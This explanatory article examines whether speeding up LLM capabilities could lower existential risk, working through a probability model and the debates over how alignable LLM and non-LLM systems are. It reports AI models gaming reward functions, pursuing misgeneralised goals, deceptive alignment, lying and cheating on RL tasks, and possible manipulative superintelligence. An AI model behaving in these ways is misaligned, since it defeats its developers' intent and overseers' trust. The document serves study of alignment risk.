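# Can advancing large language models reduce existential risk by making the first superintelligence LLM-based?

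## What is the claim, and where does it come from?

One argument in AI safety is that someone who wants to prevent an AI catastrophe may do more good by making large language models (LLMs) more capable than by researching how to make them safe. LLMs are the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, and they get most of their abilities from learning to predict text. The argument depends on the assumption that more than one kind of AI could become a superintelligence, an AI far better than humans at nearly all intellectual work. If LLMs are the kind that people have the best chance of making safe, advancing them could reduce the risk by making the first superintelligence more likely to be LLM-based.

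The simplest version of the claim appears in *When capabilities work is the safe bet*, a short 2026 post on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI risk. The post compares three ways an extraordinarily able person could use their effort: making LLMs safer, making an LLM more likely to be the first superintelligence, and making some other kind of superintelligence safer. With the post's illustrative numbers, which rest on an assumption its writer calls arbitrary, advancing LLMs lowers the chance of catastrophe more than LLM safety research does. The post concludes that capabilities work can be rational for someone who cares about safety, as long as they believe LLMs are the safer route. Someone could accept this even if they thought an LLM superintelligence was quite likely to end in disaster, provided they thought the alternatives were worse.

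Safety-minded people more often choose between other options. Herd and cousin_it (2026) debate only alignment and slowing down in *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) argues that a wiser and better coordinated civilization would probably restrain AI development a good deal as systems became very powerful, and that humanity should at least give itself the option. To anyone who accepts that argument, speeding up the leading kind of AI seems to make AI more dangerous.

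### Risk, alignment and two kinds of work

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of another catastrophe from which humanity's prospects never recover. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) give the pessimistic case on behalf of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that has warned about superintelligence for many years. They argue that AI progress does not stop at human level, and that a superintelligence would very likely pursue goals, and very likely the wrong ones. They expect extinction if researchers build one with anything like current methods. Others put the danger much lower. In January 2026, David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't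 solved*. The claim about LLMs requires that one kind of AI be more dangerous than another, but it does not require either estimate.

Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* defines alignment as the problem of getting an AI system to do what its user wants. This definition concerns the system's motives, not its competence or morals, so an aligned system might be too stupid to succeed, or might run a phishing campaign for a scammer. Many writers use the word more broadly, for getting AI to act on human values in general. The old illustration of the problem is King Midas, who got exactly the golden touch he wished for and starved. *Alignment is proven tractable* (2026) retells the story and says that part of the problem is solved, since people can now convey to a computer both what their words mean and what they actually prefer. That claim is about what LLMs understand. Much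 of the disagreement about LLMs is over whether a system that understands human wishes will also act on them when it is powerful enough to do otherwise.

Capabilities work is research or engineering that makes AI systems able to do more, through larger training runs, better algorithms, or better software around the model. Safety work makes a given kind of AI less likely to cause catastrophe, for instance by finding ways to detect deception or monitor what a system does. The two overlap, and *Confused why a “capabilities research is good for alignment progress” position* uses the example of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions. Some of its answers reminded readers of a student bluffing through an exam, and a developer who only wants accurate answers has a commercial reason to find and stop such pretence. Safety is a much smaller field, though. Transformer puts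 the number of full-time researchers on catastrophic AI risk at about 100 when OpenAI introduced GPT-1 and about 600 by 2025, which is a small part of AI research as a whole.

People have defended capabilities work on safety grounds before, but for different reasons. The InstructGPT example belongs to an argument that improving AI systems itself produces progress on alignment. *A case for capabilities work on AI as net positive* relies mainly on its writer's revised view that deceptive alignment, in which an AI behaves well in training while concealing other aims, is far less likely than they had thought. The claim about LLMs depends on neither reason. It would still hold if capabilities work taught us nothing about alignment and deception remained a serious danger in LLMs, as long as the danger were greater in other kinds of AI.

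### How developers make an LLM

The first stage is pretraining. Developers run a very large body of text, most of it written by people, through a neural network, which is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. They split the text into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each point the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. An algorithm called stochastic gradient descent then slightly changes every parameter in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and repeats this over a vast number of small batches of text. To predict well, the network has to learn grammar, facts and a good deal about how people reason, plan and justify themselves. *A Bitter Lesson Approach to Aligning AGI and ASI* describes the result as human intelligence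 distilled by imitation, and points out that the network also imitates deception, prejudice and power-seeking.

A pretrained network continues text but does not yet behave like an assistant. Developers therefore fine-tune it, training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to questions. They also apply reinforcement learning (RL), in which a human rater, another model or an automatic test scores the model's answers or actions, and training makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely. Much of the recent progress of these models in mathematics and programming comes from RL, during which they also learn to write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer.

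An older picture of advanced AI did not include pretraining on human text. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, for example, learned Go by playing millions of simulated games against itself. According to Transformer, when this kind of RL was the dominant approach, nobody could see clearly how to teach such a system human values. Most of the optimism about LLMs comes from the contrast between a system that starts from human writing and one that starts from trial and error.

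A language model agent is a program that calls an LLM repeatedly to plan and act towards a goal. The program gives the model the goal and prompts it for a next step, carries out that step (such as searching the web or running code), adds the result to the model's input and prompts it again. AutoGPT was a well-known early example. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, describes such agents as assemblies of LLM parts, each of which does a task that humans can understand and passes on its result in a form they can read. Improving either the model or the program around it can therefore make an agent more capable, and both count as LLM capabilities work.

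### What counts as LLM-based

In this argument, an LLM-based system is an AI trained much as today's LLMs are. It is first pretrained on large amounts of data about the world, mostly human text but often images and other material too, and then trained further with fine-tuning, RL or both. Any system that gets its main abilities this way counts, whether it chats, writes code or controls a robot. A non-LLM system gets its main abilities in some other way.

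That second category is wide. The example closest to current practice would be an LLM that keeps learning after release and gains most of its abilities by adding to a store of memories, without changing its parameters. A hybrid might draw much of its power from a symbolic system, which uses explicit rules and logic. Another AI might learn to pursue goals, perhaps through RL, before it had any broad picture of the world, the reverse of the order in which LLMs learn. A large society of AI agents might become far more powerful than any of its members, as human societies are. In the example furthest from current practice, existing AIs might build a successor by hand and write knowledge of law or chemistry directly into its parameters.

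The non-LLM system discussed most in this debate is brain-like AGI. The researcher Steven Byrnes uses this term for a general AI that would learn and plan mainly by model-based RL, building a model of the world from experience and using it to choose actions that lead to reward. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, expects superintelligence to come from this kind of AI and does not expect LLMs to scale that far. He thinks human brains already work roughly this way, with the cortex as a general learning algorithm that starts out almost blank.

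One commenter on Byrnes's post proposed the label "LLM++" for a system that is largely an LLM with other components added. The first superintelligence could easily be such a system, and it would fit poorly into a strict division between LLMs and non-LLMs. Another commenter objected that brain-like AI is only one of a wide range of possible successors to LLMs, some safer than others. Any single estimate of the danger of "non-LLM" superintelligence is therefore an average over systems with little in common, and it depends on which of them one thinks likely to appear.

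### Differential technological development

The claim applies an older idea. In a 2002 paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed "differential technological development", meaning trying to "retard the implementation of dangerous technologies" and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that make other technologies less hazardous. Bostrom thought nobody could reliably stop a technology with large commercial potential, because people get around bans, but that people could affect how fast different technologies develop and possibly in what order. He wanted defences against destructive nanotechnology to be in place before the means of attack spread, and vaccines, drugs and sensors to advance while biological weapons lagged. Nielsen (2024), who goes through the passage line by line in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, thinks Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly. He compares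 them to a front-door lock, which is worth having even though it will not stop a determined burglar.

In Bostrom's examples, the favoured technology protects people against the other one, as a vaccine protects against a pathogen. LLMs and their rivals, however, are both dangerous routes to superintelligence, and the hoped-for benefit of advancing LLMs is that they would take the place of something worse. Bostrom touched on a similar case in 2002, in which safety might be a reason to advance one of two competing routes to superintelligence. He argued that having nanotechnology before superintelligence would do little to make superintelligence less risky, but he allowed a possible exception. It might matter that humanity reach superintelligence through uploading, the copying of human minds into computers, rather than through AI, and nanotechnology would make uploading much easier.

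Calling LLM development "differential" adds nothing to the case for it, because it can be unclear whether a technology is protective or dangerous. Nielsen has heard well-informed people call brain–computer interfaces obviously protective, and others call them obviously dangerous. A missile shield defends a country but may also tempt it to strike first. Bostrom's paper even listed superintelligence among the technologies worth having early, reasoning that it would help against other threats. Nielsen suspects few people would accept that classification today. The case for advancing LLMs depends on whether they are safer and whether advancing them displaces something worse.

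### Lineage

The parts of the argument came from people who did not all share its conclusion. In 2023 Christiano, an alignment researcher, called language model agents an unusually safe way to build powerful AI. But he was comparing agents made of understandable steps with ever larger models trained as a single block, and both options are LLM-based. He guessed that better agents were good for safety on balance, but he was hesitant about speeding them up for that reason and said he would "strongly discourage anyone" from making it their way of improving safety. In the same year *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, by the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini, argued that agents built on language models are safer than agents that learn by RL from the start, which is close to the comparison the claim needs. In 2025 Byrnes described a rival, non-LLM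 route to superintelligence in detail. He estimated that probably more than 95% of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance saw LLMs as lying on a smooth path to superintelligence, and he explained why he disagreed. By May 2026 another LessWrong post, *The LLM Paradigm Is Well-Suited For Alignment*, was defending the premise that the world had been lucky in its leading kind of AI. *When capabilities work is the safe bet* combined that premise with the possibility of a rival and concluded that advancing LLMs could reduce existential risk.

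### The four assumptions

The conclusion follows only if all of these are true:

1. An LLM-based superintelligence would be less likely to cause existential catastrophe than a non-LLM one. The comparison has to hold for superintelligent systems, and good behaviour in today's chatbots is at best indirect evidence about those.
2. A non-LLM system has a real chance of arriving first. If LLMs were certain to win, pushing them forward could not improve the order.
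3. Additional work on LLMs changes which kind arrives first. The writer of the 2026 post concedes that this could be far harder than the other improvements on offer, since so many people are already trying to build an LLM superintelligence.
4. The gain from a better order outweighs the preparation time lost. Faster progress on LLMs may bring superintelligence sooner, whichever kind it is, and leave researchers and governments fewer years to get ready.

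## How does the probability calculation work?

The calculation needs three estimates. One is p, the probability that the first superintelligence is LLM-based, given that somebody builds a superintelligence at all. The other two are d_L, the probability of existential catastrophe if the first superintelligence is LLM-based, and d_N, the same probability if it is not. The total risk, D, is

D = p·d_L + (1 − p)·d_N

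The product p·d_L is the probability that an LLM-based superintelligence comes first and a catastrophe follows. A non-LLM system comes first with probability 1 − p, so the probability that one comes first and a catastrophe follows is (1 − p)·d_N. Adding the two products is correct because only one system can be first. Most dangers are not mutually exclusive. *Defence from extinction and log-odds* (Howes, 2020) considers several independent sources of extinction risk, so the total risk there is one minus the probability of surviving them all.

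D is an average of d_L and d_N, weighted by how likely each kind of system is to come first, so it always lies between them. If LLMs are the safer kind, raising p lowers D towards d_L. Even if an LLM were certain to come first, the risk would still be d_L, which only safety work could reduce.

Both danger estimates have to concern the same event. In the comments on *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, a LessWrong post about asking people for their probability of doom, one commenter complains that people use p(doom) for the probability of AI takeover, of human extinction and of the loss of all future value, which may be quite different. Another commenter warns that an estimate could be far too high if it assumes developers will build superintelligence with present techniques, because they will have other techniques by then. On that view, d_L should describe the danger from the LLM-based systems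 that people would actually build, with the safety methods available at the time.

### A worked example

Suppose the two kinds are equally likely to come first (p = 0.5), an LLM-based superintelligence has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe (d_L = 0.2), and a non-LLM one has a 95% chance (d_N = 0.95). Then D = 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.575, or 57.5%.

Suppose one very able person could change any one of these numbers by a tenth of its value and had to choose which.

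| Use of effort | Change | New total risk | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM safety work | d_L falls from 0.20 to 0.18 | 56.5% | 1.0 point |
| LLM capabilities work | p rises from 0.50 to 0.55 | 53.75% | 3.75 points |
| Non-LLM safety work | d_N falls from 0.95 to 0.855 | 52.75% | 4.75 points |

LLM safety work reduces the risk only a little here because it cuts d_L by a tenth, and d_L is already fairly low. Capabilities work makes neither kind of system safer, but in 5 cases out of 100 it makes the first superintelligence LLM-based when it otherwise wouldn't have been. In those cases the danger drops by 75 points, from 95% to 20%, so the overall reduction is 0.05 × 75 = 3.75 points.

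The savings are in percentage points, which the textbook chapter *Measuring and accumulating risk* recommends for changes in absolute risk. Relative to the original 57.5%, capabilities work reduces the risk by about 6.5%. The distinction matters because the effort in this example is a proportional change (a tenth of p, d_L or d_N), while the result is a difference in percentage points.

These inputs are chosen to match the savings in *When capabilities work is the safe bet*, which are 1% for LLM safety work, "almost an additional 3%" for capabilities work, and a further percentage point for non-LLM safety work. Few other inputs would fit. A saving of one point from LLM safety work requires p·d_L to be 0.1. If non-LLM safety work then saves exactly one point more than capabilities work, p must equal 1 − p, so p is 0.5 and d_L is 0.2. "Almost an additional 3%" doesn't determine d_N exactly,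 but d_N must be above 90%.

The best of the three options in the example is non-LLM safety work, which the post calls the Steven Byrnes route, after the researcher who expects superintelligence to come from brain-like AGI. By the example's numbers, capabilities work is a better choice than LLM safety work for a safety-minded person, but not the best one.

Knowing somebody's total risk does not tell us which option they should prefer. Suppose a second person puts both d_L and d_N at 57.5%. Their D is also 57.5%, but it does not depend on p, so capabilities work does not lower it, while either kind of safety work lowers it by about 2.9 points. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes a similar complaint in the thread that *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces. He says that people who give the same number may have wildly different pictures of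 what will happen.

### When capabilities work comes out ahead

Let r be the proportional change, which was 0.1 in the example. The savings are then:

- LLM safety work: r·p·d_L
- LLM capabilities work: r·p·(d_N − d_L)
- Non-LLM safety work: r·(1 − p)·d_N

Capabilities work reduces risk more than LLM safety work does when d_N − d_L is greater than d_L, that is, when d_N is more than twice d_L. The values of p and r cancel out of this comparison. The condition is demanding because LLMs have to be less than half as dangerous as the alternative, not just less dangerous. If d_L is 60% and d_N is 95%, LLMs are safer by 35 points, yet LLM safety work reduces risk by 3 points and capabilities work by only 1.75.

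The condition also excludes anyone who thinks an LLM-based superintelligence is more likely than not to end in catastrophe, since d_N cannot exceed 100%. Pessimists such as Bensinger and colleagues, who expect extinction from anything like current methods, would have to put d_L very high. With d_L at 95% and d_N at 99%, capabilities work would lower D by only 0.2 percentage points, against 4.75 for LLM safety work. The calculation favours capabilities work over LLM safety work only for someone who is fairly optimistic about LLMs and much more worried about a superintelligence built another way.

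The comparison with non-LLM safety work does depend on p. Capabilities work wins when p·(d_N − d_L) is greater than (1 − p)·d_N, which rearranges to

p/(1 − p) > d_N/(d_N − d_L)

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.95/0.75, or about 1.27, so p must exceed about 0.56. The right-hand side is above 1 whenever d_L is above zero, which means p must exceed 0.5. With equal proportional changes, capabilities work can therefore never beat non-LLM safety work for someone who thinks LLM-based and non-LLM superintelligence are equally likely to come first, however safe they believe LLMs to be.

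Few people can give any of these estimates precisely, and *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* recommends ranges for that reason. Suppose someone holds d_N at 95% but can only place d_L between 10% and 60%. At p = 0.5, the low end of that range gives 4.25 points for capabilities work and 0.5 for LLM safety work. At the high end, LLM safety work scores higher. The two options tie when d_L is 47.5%, so this person can't rank them until they can say whether d_L is above or below that figure.

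One commenter on the same post distrusts any calculation with such numbers. They regard a probability as a summary of someone's thoughts that conveys very little about how the person arrived at it. Another values the clarity, and the chance to check whether a person's estimates are consistent with each other. I don't need to settle that dispute to use the ranking conditions, which require only a modest consistency check.

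The conditions help with that second purpose. For example, someone who estimates d_L at 60% and d_N at 95%, but still prefers capabilities work to LLM safety work, must also believe that p is easier to change than d_L.

### Why equal percentage changes mislead

The effort a 10% change takes, and the benefit it brings, depend on where it occurs. Howes compares halving an extinction risk of 50% with halving one of 1%. If each is a one-time risk and survival has a fixed value, halving the larger risk is fifty times as valuable. If each is instead a yearly risk and the halving is permanent, halving the smaller risk is more valuable, because it adds an expected 100 years of survival, compared with 2 years for the larger one.

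Percentage changes in the estimate p also cause a problem, because p appears in both terms of the formula. Raising p lowers 1 − p by the same amount, but the proportional changes can be very different. At p = 0.9, a 10% increase takes p to 0.99, which saves 6.75 points and removes nine-tenths of the non-LLM system's chance of coming first. If the same kind of effort is described as a 10% cut in the non-LLM system's chance, p rises only to 0.91, which saves 0.75 points. At p = 0.95, a 10% increase gives 1.045, which is not a probability.

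Using odds avoids this problem. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a probability of 0.50 is odds of 1 to 1, and 0.55 is odds of 11 to 9. The push from 0.50 to 0.55 in the worked example multiplies the odds by 11/9. At p = 0.9 the odds are 9 to 1, and the same push makes them 11 to 1, which is a probability of 11/12, or about 0.917. Capabilities work then reduces risk by 1.25 points. LLM safety work cuts d_L from 0.20 to 0.18, which matters in nine cases out of ten, so it reduces risk by 1.8 points and now ranks above capabilities work.

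The same push might raise p less when LLMs are already likely to win the race. Suppose the uncertainty about how many years will separate the arrival of the two kinds of superintelligence follows a logistic distribution (a bell-shaped curve with slightly fatter tails than the normal one) with a standard deviation of about nine years. Raising p from 0.50 to 0.55 then takes one extra year of lead for LLMs. At p = 0.9, LLMs already have an expected lead of about eleven years, and a twelfth year changes the winner in few of the cases they would otherwise lose.

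The next table keeps d_L at 0.2 and d_N at 0.95 and varies p. Capabilities work multiplies the odds by 11/9 in every row, and each kind of safety work still cuts its own danger estimate by 10%. The savings are in percentage points.

| p | Total risk | LLM safety work | LLM capabilities work | Non-LLM safety work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 87.5% | 0.20 | 1.47 | 8.55 |
| 0.5 | 57.5% | 1.00 | 3.75 | 4.75 |
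| 0.7 | 42.5% | 1.40 | 3.03 | 2.85 |
| 0.9 | 27.5% | 1.80 | 1.25 | 0.95 |

Capabilities work comes first only when p is between about 0.65 and 0.86. Someone who shares Byrnes's view in *Foom & Doom 1* that LLMs will not scale to superintelligence has a very low p, and should work on the safety of non-LLM systems. Byrnes also describes a large group of researchers who grant, when asked directly, that AI methods might change before superintelligence, but who answer every other question as if they won't. Their p is in effect close to 1, and they should work on LLM safety. The case for capabilities work is strongest for people between these camps, who think the first superintelligence will probably, but not certainly, be LLM-based.

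Bostrom reached a similar conclusion about brain emulation (uploading) as a rival to AI. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading guide to his book *Superintelligence*, one condition that favours promoting emulation is expecting the two technologies to arrive at about the same time.

The odds correction has so far applied only to p, and applying it to the danger estimates changes the ranking again. Cutting d_N from 0.95 to 0.855 lowers the odds of catastrophe from 19:1 to about 6:1, a much larger shift than a factor of 11/9. If each option instead shifts the odds by a factor of 11/9, then at p = 0.5 capabilities work still saves 3.75 points, LLM safety work saves about 1.5, and non-LLM safety work, which came first in the original example, saves only about 0.5.

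Neither scale is clearly the right one. Howes wanted a scale on which every further step of risk reduction would deserve the same resources, but was unsure whether one exists. Statisticians use the logarithm of the odds mostly because it is mathematically convenient, and Howes quotes the statistician Paul Allison as saying that this does not make it more realistic. Using odds keeps p below 1 and treats the two kinds of system alike, so it is a better default than using equal percentages. But the rank of non-LLM safety work depends so heavily on the scale that the calculation cannot determine it without evidence about how much a given effort would achieve.

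### How movable is each number?

The post's writer anticipates this difficulty, telling readers not to take the numbers seriously and noting that some problems are harder to make progress on than others. For example, p could be far harder to change than the danger estimates because so many people already work on LLMs, and making a non-LLM superintelligence safe might be so hard that any effort on it is wasted. In an interactive version of the calculation, readers can enter their own numbers and see how the options rank.

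In the example, capabilities work has some margin over LLM safety work. At p = 0.5, raising p by about 2.7%, from 0.500 to 0.513, reduces risk as much as cutting d_L by 10%. So p could be almost four times harder to move than d_L, in proportional terms, before LLM safety work caught up. Capabilities work has no margin over non-LLM safety work, which is already ahead and stays ahead as long as the effort that raises p by 10% could instead cut d_N by at least 7.9%.

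A 10% change is also a lot for one person to achieve. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety* describes a calculator for the impact of a safety career. Its writer is least confident about how much safety research reduces risk, which they say nobody has measured. The only framework they found assumes that each doubling of all research effort so far reduces risk by a fixed proportion. A commenter on *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* also recommends this approach. One suggestion was 5–10% per doubling. On those figures, cutting d_L by 10% would take one or two doublings, so the imagined genius would have to contribute one to three times as much as the whole field has so far.

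These figures are guesses, and the calculator's writer notes that the estimated effect of the whole field could be 0.03 or 3 percentage points, depending almost entirely on this one assumption. They also cover only safety research, so they can't be used to estimate how far one more researcher or laboratory could shift p, which is a separate empirical question. The risk reductions in the tables are best read as comparisons between large efforts of an assumed size, and an ordinary career would achieve a small fraction of any of them.

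### What the formula leaves out

The example changes one number at a time, but real work may change several. Capabilities work that raises p might also raise d_L and d_N, for instance by leaving less time to prepare for either kind of system. If p′ is the new value of p, the full change in total risk is

change in D = −(p′ − p)·(d_N − d_L) + p′·(change in d_L) + (1 − p′)·(change in d_N)

The first term is the benefit of the better order, 3.75 points in the example. If d_L and d_N both rise by 3.75 points, to 23.75% and 98.75%, the other two terms add 3.75 points and cancel the benefit. A larger rise makes capabilities work harmful on balance. If only d_L rises, it has to go from 20% to about 26.8% to cancel the benefit. A rise in d_N alone could not cancel it, because d_N is already too close to 100%.

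When an LLM-based system is already likely to be the first superintelligence, smaller side effects can cancel the benefit of the push. At p = 0.9 the push reduces the risk by 1.25 points, so a rise of 1.25 points in both dangers cancels it. Side effects can also help. If capabilities work taught researchers something that made LLMs safer, d_L would fall and the reduction would grow. LLM safety work could itself raise p, because a more reliable model is a more useful product.

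The formula also assumes that somebody builds a superintelligence. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* recommends separating the risk if people build superintelligence soon, under present conditions, from the risk all things considered, because how hard superintelligence is to handle and how competently humanity will act are different questions. D is a conditional risk, so it would not change if a treaty halved the chance that anyone ever built a superintelligence.

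To include prevention, let q be the probability that somebody builds a superintelligence within the period of interest, and suppose for simplicity that the world is otherwise safe. The overall risk is then q·D. Capabilities work in the example lowers D from 57.5% to 53.75%, but a rise in q of about 7% of its value, say from 50% to 53.5%, is enough to cancel this reduction. One commenter on the same post observes that other existential risks complicate the calculation. Someone who worries more about those, and less about AI, might want to leave AI alone or even speed it up, because a good superintelligence could help against them.

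The formula omits delay for the same reason, so it gives the same D for a superintelligence next year and one in thirty years unless somebody adjusts p, d_L and d_N for the date. Timing was the most important tiebreaker when participants in a 2011 workshop considered whether humanity should accelerate the technology behind brain emulation. A passage from the workshop's report appears in the discussion under *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress toward a positive Singularity?*. Work on emulation would, if anything, bring machine superintelligence sooner, and the participants thought that earlier arrival probably made a good outcome less likely. They tentatively guessed that humanity should not accelerate the technology. A reader of the report asked whether the same argument would not also rule out accelerating AI built from scratch.

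## Are LLM-based systems easier to align than the alternatives?

Capabilities work beats LLM safety work in the calculation only if a non-LLM superintelligence would be more than twice as dangerous as an LLM-based one. Neither system exists, so nobody can measure these dangers, and the case for a large gap is theoretical. It rests on differences in how the two kinds of AI get their abilities and goals.

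### Learning from people

When an AI's output turns out to be part of a clever plan, there must be an explanation, because random outputs almost never are. Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) that for today's LLMs, the explanation is nearly always that a person would have written something similar in that situation. During pretraining, an LLM that sees a certain word come next directly becomes more likely to output that word. Byrnes thinks nothing in the human brain works this way, since hearing speech involves predicting sounds, speaking involves sending commands to the mouth, and there is no simple translation between the two. People copy each other when they want to, as when someone they admire takes up skateboarding, whereas a pretrained LLM copies without any such motive.

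He illustrates the point with figures he calls "somewhat-made-up". A network with random parameters might have a 1 in 10^50 chance of producing a correct proof of a difficult theorem. Pretraining might raise that to 0.1%, training on human or AI ratings to 1%, and RL with automatic checking to 30%. On these figures, pretraining accounts for 47 of the roughly 49.5 orders of magnitude of improvement, or about 95%.

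Imitation matters for safety because kindness in human writing is seldom part of a scheme. A system that reproduces what people write will mostly reproduce sincere kindness, along with the desires and habits behind it. Brain-like AGI would not acquire desires or habits this way. If it watched a man queue for ice cream, it could learn that queueing gets you ice cream, but it would join the queue only if it already wanted some. Similarly, watching people treat each other well would teach it how people respond to good treatment without making it want to treat them well. Its desires would come from its reward signal, and Byrnes expects it to manipulate people as it would any other complicated mechanism in its surroundings.

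Byrnes restates the contrast in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026). He thinks an AI can accomplish impressive things only by imitating people or by consequentialism, his term for searching for actions that achieve its objective. A powerful search produces harsh behavior even from a mild objective. If the objective is that a person be happy, forcibly drugging them scores well. Similarly, a penalty for lying in effect penalizes only getting caught. Humans also plan for results, but evolution gave them social instincts, which Byrnes guesses amount to dozens or hundreds of lines of code in the brain's reward function. He is trying to work out what those instincts are. His very high estimate of d_N assumes that nobody finds a solution of this sort in time.

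Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to *Foom & Doom 2* that the two kinds of AI have more in common than this. Byrnes usually compares brain-like AGI to MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games and Atari games by RL and planned with its own model of each game. Greenblatt agrees that MuZero and an LLM can differ greatly in how hard they are to align. But he expects many or most safety techniques to transfer, including training on human ratings, interpretability (studying what happens inside a network) and control (safeguards meant to work even if the AI is misaligned). He also thinks a MuZero-style system would probably use an LLM as a component.

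Byrnes had already explained why he doubted that training on human ratings would transfer to brain-like AGI. In an LLM, the ratings gently favour some existing behaviours over others, and developers often add a penalty for drifting far from the pretrained network. In brain-like AGI, RL would have to build all the behaviour from nothing. That requires much stronger optimisation, which tends to exploit mistakes in a learned reward model. An LLM optimised too hard against a reward model starts producing nonsense, but Byrnes thinks a competent planner would intelligently pursue some strange goal.

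Other critics dispute that an AI must either imitate humans or be ruthless. One commenter on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* suggests that an LLM trained to plan for results could keep human-like goals because it first learned to imitate humans. Another thinks there is a more than 50% chance that training such AIs in good character, before and during later learning, will keep them decent, but is more nervous about superintelligence.

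Byrnes answers with a thought experiment in which someone seals millions of LLMs in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years, hoping they will develop new sciences. To do this, the LLMs would have to keep changing their own parameters and would need some standard for deciding which new ideas to keep. He claims that this standard would amount to an objective function, which would gradually overwhelm what they had learned from human text. The second commenter replies that character training could continue inside the box, and that people also interpret new experiences in light of their existing values.

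If Greenblatt is right, d_N is lower than Byrnes thinks, and advancing LLMs reduces risk by less. If the commenters are right about character, d_L stays low even for very capable LLMs, and the case for advancing them is stronger. An optimist about alignment in general could easily accept both claims, and would then have little reason to care which kind of AI comes first.

### Stating a goal in words

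An RL system needs a reward function, a formula that scores what it does. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini collect examples of reward misspecification, in which the formula rewards behavior the designers didn't want. In one experiment, researchers wanted a robot to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. It learned to flip the red brick over instead. An AI playing a boat-racing game earned points for hitting targets along the course, so it circled in a lagoon hitting the same targets and never finished the race.

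Goal misgeneralisation is a separate problem, in which the reward is correct but the AI learns the wrong goal from it. Researchers trained one agent to open chests with keys in a world with many chests and few keys. When there were many keys and few chests, it kept collecting keys. Keys had always led to reward, so the agent had learned to pursue them for their own sake. Other agents, trained to find cheese in a maze, learned to head for the upper right corner, where the cheese had usually been.

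With a language agent, a developer can write "Put the red Legos on top of the blue Legos" and leave the rest to the LLM's common sense. An LLM has enough background knowledge to tell that flipping a brick isn't stacking, or that spare keys are useless once every chest is open. If colour and shape always coincide in the training environment, the developer can tell the agent which one matters. *The LLM Paradigm Is Well-Suited For Alignment* adds that LLMs learn to talk, and learn about human values, well before they are capable enough to take over. It argues that developers could therefore ask a model during training whether the process is giving it bad drives, and get a useful answer before those drives become entrenched.

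How much easier this makes the problem depends on how complicated human values are. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) very roughly estimates that a passable description of them would take a gigabyte. Nobody could write that into a reward function by hand, but a specialised LLM small enough for a phone could probably hold it. The post also discusses an old puzzle about how to tell an AI to fill a box with diamond when it might lack the concepts "diamond" or "box". An LLM learns its concepts from human language, so this difficulty mostly disappears.

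But the same post points out that an AI could avoid killing everyone without understanding human values in any detail. Existential risk depends instead on whether the AI cares, which depends on how developers trained the network that reads the goal. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini themselves cite a case in which InstructGPT explained how to steal without getting caught. OpenAI had trained it to give helpful answers to harmless questions, but it had apparently learned to be helpful whether or not the question was harmless.

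Non-LLM systems could also share some of this advantage. Such a system could consult an LLM about what people want, and its developers could use an LLM as the judge in its reward function. According to *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, this deals with the complexity of human values for any AI that is motivated to consult an LLM, although a system under RL may still exploit the judge's errors. A non-LLM system built in a world that already has good LLMs would therefore be somewhat less dangerous than the same system built in 2015, and d_N should reflect that.

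### Plans that people can read

The agents Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini had in mind keep their beliefs, aims and plans in text files. Their main example is a 2023 experiment by Park and colleagues, who put a group of such agents in a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent began with a written backstory. The program saved each agent's observations to a file, then used the LLM to judge which memories were important, draw general conclusions from them, and plan the agent's day. One agent, Sam Moore, woke up intending to run in a local election, and by evening the whole town was discussing his chances. Anyone could find out what Sam was planning by reading his file.

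The neural network that writes the plans is still hard to understand. The two philosophers compare it to a human brain, since we learn little from people's neurons but can usually explain what they do by their reasons. If an agent writes down its reasons, a person or a weaker AI can check them before the agent acts. The philosophers contrast such agents with Gato, a DeepMind network trained to handle text, images and games, which outputs actions without stating any reasons.

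In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Christiano also discusses agents of this type and gives several reasons to think they are safe. An agent like AutoGPT pursues its goal through individual steps that a human who understood the goal would rate highly. The LLM's guesses about what humans would do therefore affect every step, and even the models of 2023 would avoid a sub-plan that people would find unacceptable. Nobody has to turn the goal into something measurable, so the agent has no score to cheat on. Christiano thought agents might become as useful as humans before any serious cheating of this kind appeared. That now looks too hopeful, since Byrnes reports that models later lied and cheated on faulty RL tasks.

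Another reason is that when the program around an LLM does more of the work, the system can reach any given level of ability with a weaker model. This includes the level at which AI can help with alignment research or alarm governments into acting. Christiano argues that the risk of deceptive alignment depends on the complexity of whatever developers train as a single unit, so an agent made of weaker models joined by human-designed interfaces would be less likely to deceive. Breaking a task into parts that people understand also makes it easier for them to see what the whole system is doing and gives them more places to intervene. Christiano had thought for about seven years that such agents, used to help train better models, were the easiest route from AI weaker than humans to superhuman AI that people could trust.

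These reasons apply only to systems built from steps that humans can understand. Christiano expected progress on such systems to have little relevance to systems that developers optimise end to end, or to designs in which each call to the model is a meaningless cog in a larger computation. An LLM-based superintelligence could be either of those, so his reasons support a low d_L only if it is built from human-comprehensible steps.

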